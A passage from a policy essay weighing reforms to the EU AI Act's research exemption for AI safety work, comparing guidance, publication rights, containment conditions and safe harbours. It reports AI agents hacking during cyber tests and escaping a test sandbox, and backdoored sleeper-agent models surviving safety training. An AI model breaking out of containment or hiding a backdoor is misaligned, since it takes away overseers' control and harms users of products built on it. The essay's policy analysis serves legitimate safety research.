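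Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then reported further cases. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute is restricting when agents in its cyber tests can reach the internet and adding real-time monitoring to detect and block malicious ones.

Testers had deliberately made these models less safe, and some of the best-equipped teams in the world failed to contain them. Nobody had trained the models to deceive, so they were not model organisms in the strict sense, but a deceptive model of the same ability would be at least as hard to contain. This does not apply to a small model that runs on a sealed server and can only answer questions, because it has no tools for breaking into anything.

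Copied weights pose a different danger. The backdoors in the sleeper agent models survived safety training, so a company that built on such a model without reading its label could end up selling a product that still had the backdoor. Anyone could find the trigger in the published paper. An explicit name and a warning on the download page would prevent most of these accidents, but would not help with renamed copies.

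Deliberate misuse is harder to prevent, and withholding a test model's weights often does little to stop it. If the base model is public, anybody with a few thousand training examples can make a similar test model. If the base model is an unreleased frontier model, however, someone who stole the test model would get the frontier model's abilities along with the planted flaw. This is a reason to make security conditions depend on what a model can do and whether others already have it.

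### The case for a wide exemption

Supporters of a wide exemption can cite the Act's purposes, which include trustworthy AI and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Regulators cannot pursue these aims without knowing how models fail, and developers have commercial reasons not to disclose some failures. Wernick and Meding make this case even for prohibited systems, because scientists may have to study them to build better ones.

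The British institute's findings only partly support this. They show the value of testing by someone other than the developer, but the people who need the exemption, such as university groups and lone researchers, lack the standing of a government body.

Unclear rules are also hardest for small research centres, which, as Bizzaro and Napolitano note, often have no compliance staff. A large company can pay for a legal opinion on the words "sole purpose" and organise its work around it, while a small laboratory may avoid the project. A narrow but vague exemption could therefore leave honest researchers afraid to rely on it, while the firms Colonna worries about could still exploit it.

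The present wording also makes the exemption depend on a project's motive, which has odd results. Meszaros and colleagues point out that some public funders require a private partner as a condition of the grant, even for work with no obvious application. A university with such a grant might have trouble showing that its purpose is purely scientific. It is also unclear whether a diagnostic tool is exempt if its developers start it as a product but finish it purely for science, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the tool could hurt anyone.

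Kostov (2026) finds it remarkable that a complete exclusion of scientific research can still seem insufficient, and attributes this to the Act's distinction between purely scientific and more product-oriented work. Clearer conditions might therefore help researchers more than broader ones.

Wernick and Meding accept that some systems should stay unpublished, even in science. But they object that the Act tries to control research with duties written for manufacturers, and they argue that safeguards designed for research would work better.

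### Five possible repairs

No single reform would help all four projects.

| Reform | A: deceptive model kept in-house | B: published weights and demo | C: outsider testing a chatbot | D: company testing its agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official guidance | Could confirm that a fine-tuned commercial model qualifies | Could settle when a free upload is commercial | No help | Could define "real-world conditions" |
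| Right to publish research artefacts | No help | Would protect the weights; the demo depends on the drafting | Would help only if it overrode company terms | No help |
| Exemption conditional on containment | Would replace the argument about purpose | Would help only if access were limited | No help | Would cover the simulation |
| Small-firm treatment for research bodies | No help | Little help | No help | No change |
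| Statutory safe harbour | No help | No help | Could protect her from lawsuits and prosecution | No help |

**Guidance** is the easiest of these options, and the Commission has already acknowledged the need for it. Wernick and Meding want the guidance to explain how models differ from systems, when academic publishing triggers duties, and whether a licence or disclaimer limiting a model to scientific use has legal effect. They also want it to cover research on prohibited and high-risk systems.

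For Project D, the most useful addition would be an explanation of "real-world conditions", a term the Act never defines on its own. Suppose the company lets its agent read employees' real inboxes but blocks every reply. Meszaros and colleagues discuss a similar case, a diagnostic system that listens silently in a hospital room. They think running it for its intended purpose may be a real-world test even if nobody there sees its output, while checking the hardware or the data connection may still count as development. On that reasoning, an agent meant to handle email would be in a real-world test as soon as it started sorting real messages.

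Guidance leaves little room for abuse because it cannot remove a duty that the Act imposes. Companies might copy the wording of a favourable example into their project files, so the Commission should base its examples on facts that are harder to fake, such as who relies on the output.

**A right to publish** would remove the main legal worry in Project B. Senftleben and other copyright scholars have made a comparable proposal for a mandatory, open-ended research exemption and a more flexible approach to public-private partnerships, perhaps as part of a European Research Freedom Act. They also warn that contracts can override researchers' statutory freedoms. An AI law that prevented this could let the researcher in Project C publish her findings whatever the company's terms say.

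A company could abuse a research exemption by releasing its next product as a "research artefact" with an insubstantial paper attached. To prevent this, lawmakers could limit the exemption to material that comes with enough detail for others to repeat the experiment, and withdraw it from anyone who sells the model or a service built on it. The exemption should not cover models with systemic risk. Live demos hardly need a full exemption, since a notice telling visitors that they are talking to a deceptive AI is easy to add. Excusing research demos from marking their text in machine-readable form would be enough.

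An exemption based on **containment** would depend on how a laboratory keeps a model rather than why it built it. The exemption could borrow the controlled conditions in the chemicals law that Pistillo uses for comparison, and also require a log of every session. Company safety teams would benefit most, because they could qualify through their precautions, whereas their mixed motives make it doubtful that they would meet a "sole purpose" test.

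This design has two weaknesses. First, a company could keep a powerful model "contained" for years while its staff used the output to build products, so the exemption should cover experiments on a model and not work done with it. Second, a sandbox can fail to contain a model, as OpenAI's test environment did, so an inspector would have to be able to check the actual measures. These should be stricter for more capable models. A locked server is enough for a small language model, but an agent that can hack needs something like the British institute's monitoring. If a model escapes even though the laboratory took the required measures, the laboratory should have to report it but should not lose the exemption retroactively.

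For ordinary models, containment should be an alternative to proving a scientific purpose. If it became an extra condition, a university with modest security would lose protection it has today. For the most capable models, it makes sense to require both.

Wernick and Meding also propose **small-firm treatment** for research bodies that do have to comply. These bodies would get the privileges of small companies, such as simplified technical documentation, easier access to sandboxes and help with the rules. This seems fair and would be hard to abuse, but it would do little for red-teaming, because most of these privileges concern high-risk systems. A university hospital with a diagnostic tool would gain more than a laboratory with a deceptive chatbot, and a start-up in Project D's position already has these privileges. The proposal omits the lower cap on small firms' fines, which might reassure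 a university's lawyers more than simplified documentation would.

**A statutory safe harbour** is the only one of the five aimed at people like the researcher in Project C. Bizzaro and Napolitano ask for "predictable safe harbors", but they mean protection from the AI Act's burdens, while the researcher needs protection from hacking charges and contract claims. National laws on security research offer a starting point, though they would need to be adapted for AI testing.

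Deciding whom to protect is the hard part of writing an exemption. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked researchers whose use of Claude might have helped work on biological weapons. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, they had concealed their locations and aims, and one used an automatically generated account. Anthropic did not know whether they wanted to develop a deadly pathogen. A safe harbour for everyone with a scientific post might have covered them, but one that required researchers to be open about who they are and what they are testing would not have.

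The same condition would exclude a red-teamer who returns under a false name after an unjustified ban, so she needs a quick way to challenge the ban. The law could require companies to give a reason for closing a researcher's account and to have a person review the decision within a few days. @log4j waited eleven days while much of the security world was watching. During the review, the company should still be free to refuse any request it considers dangerous.
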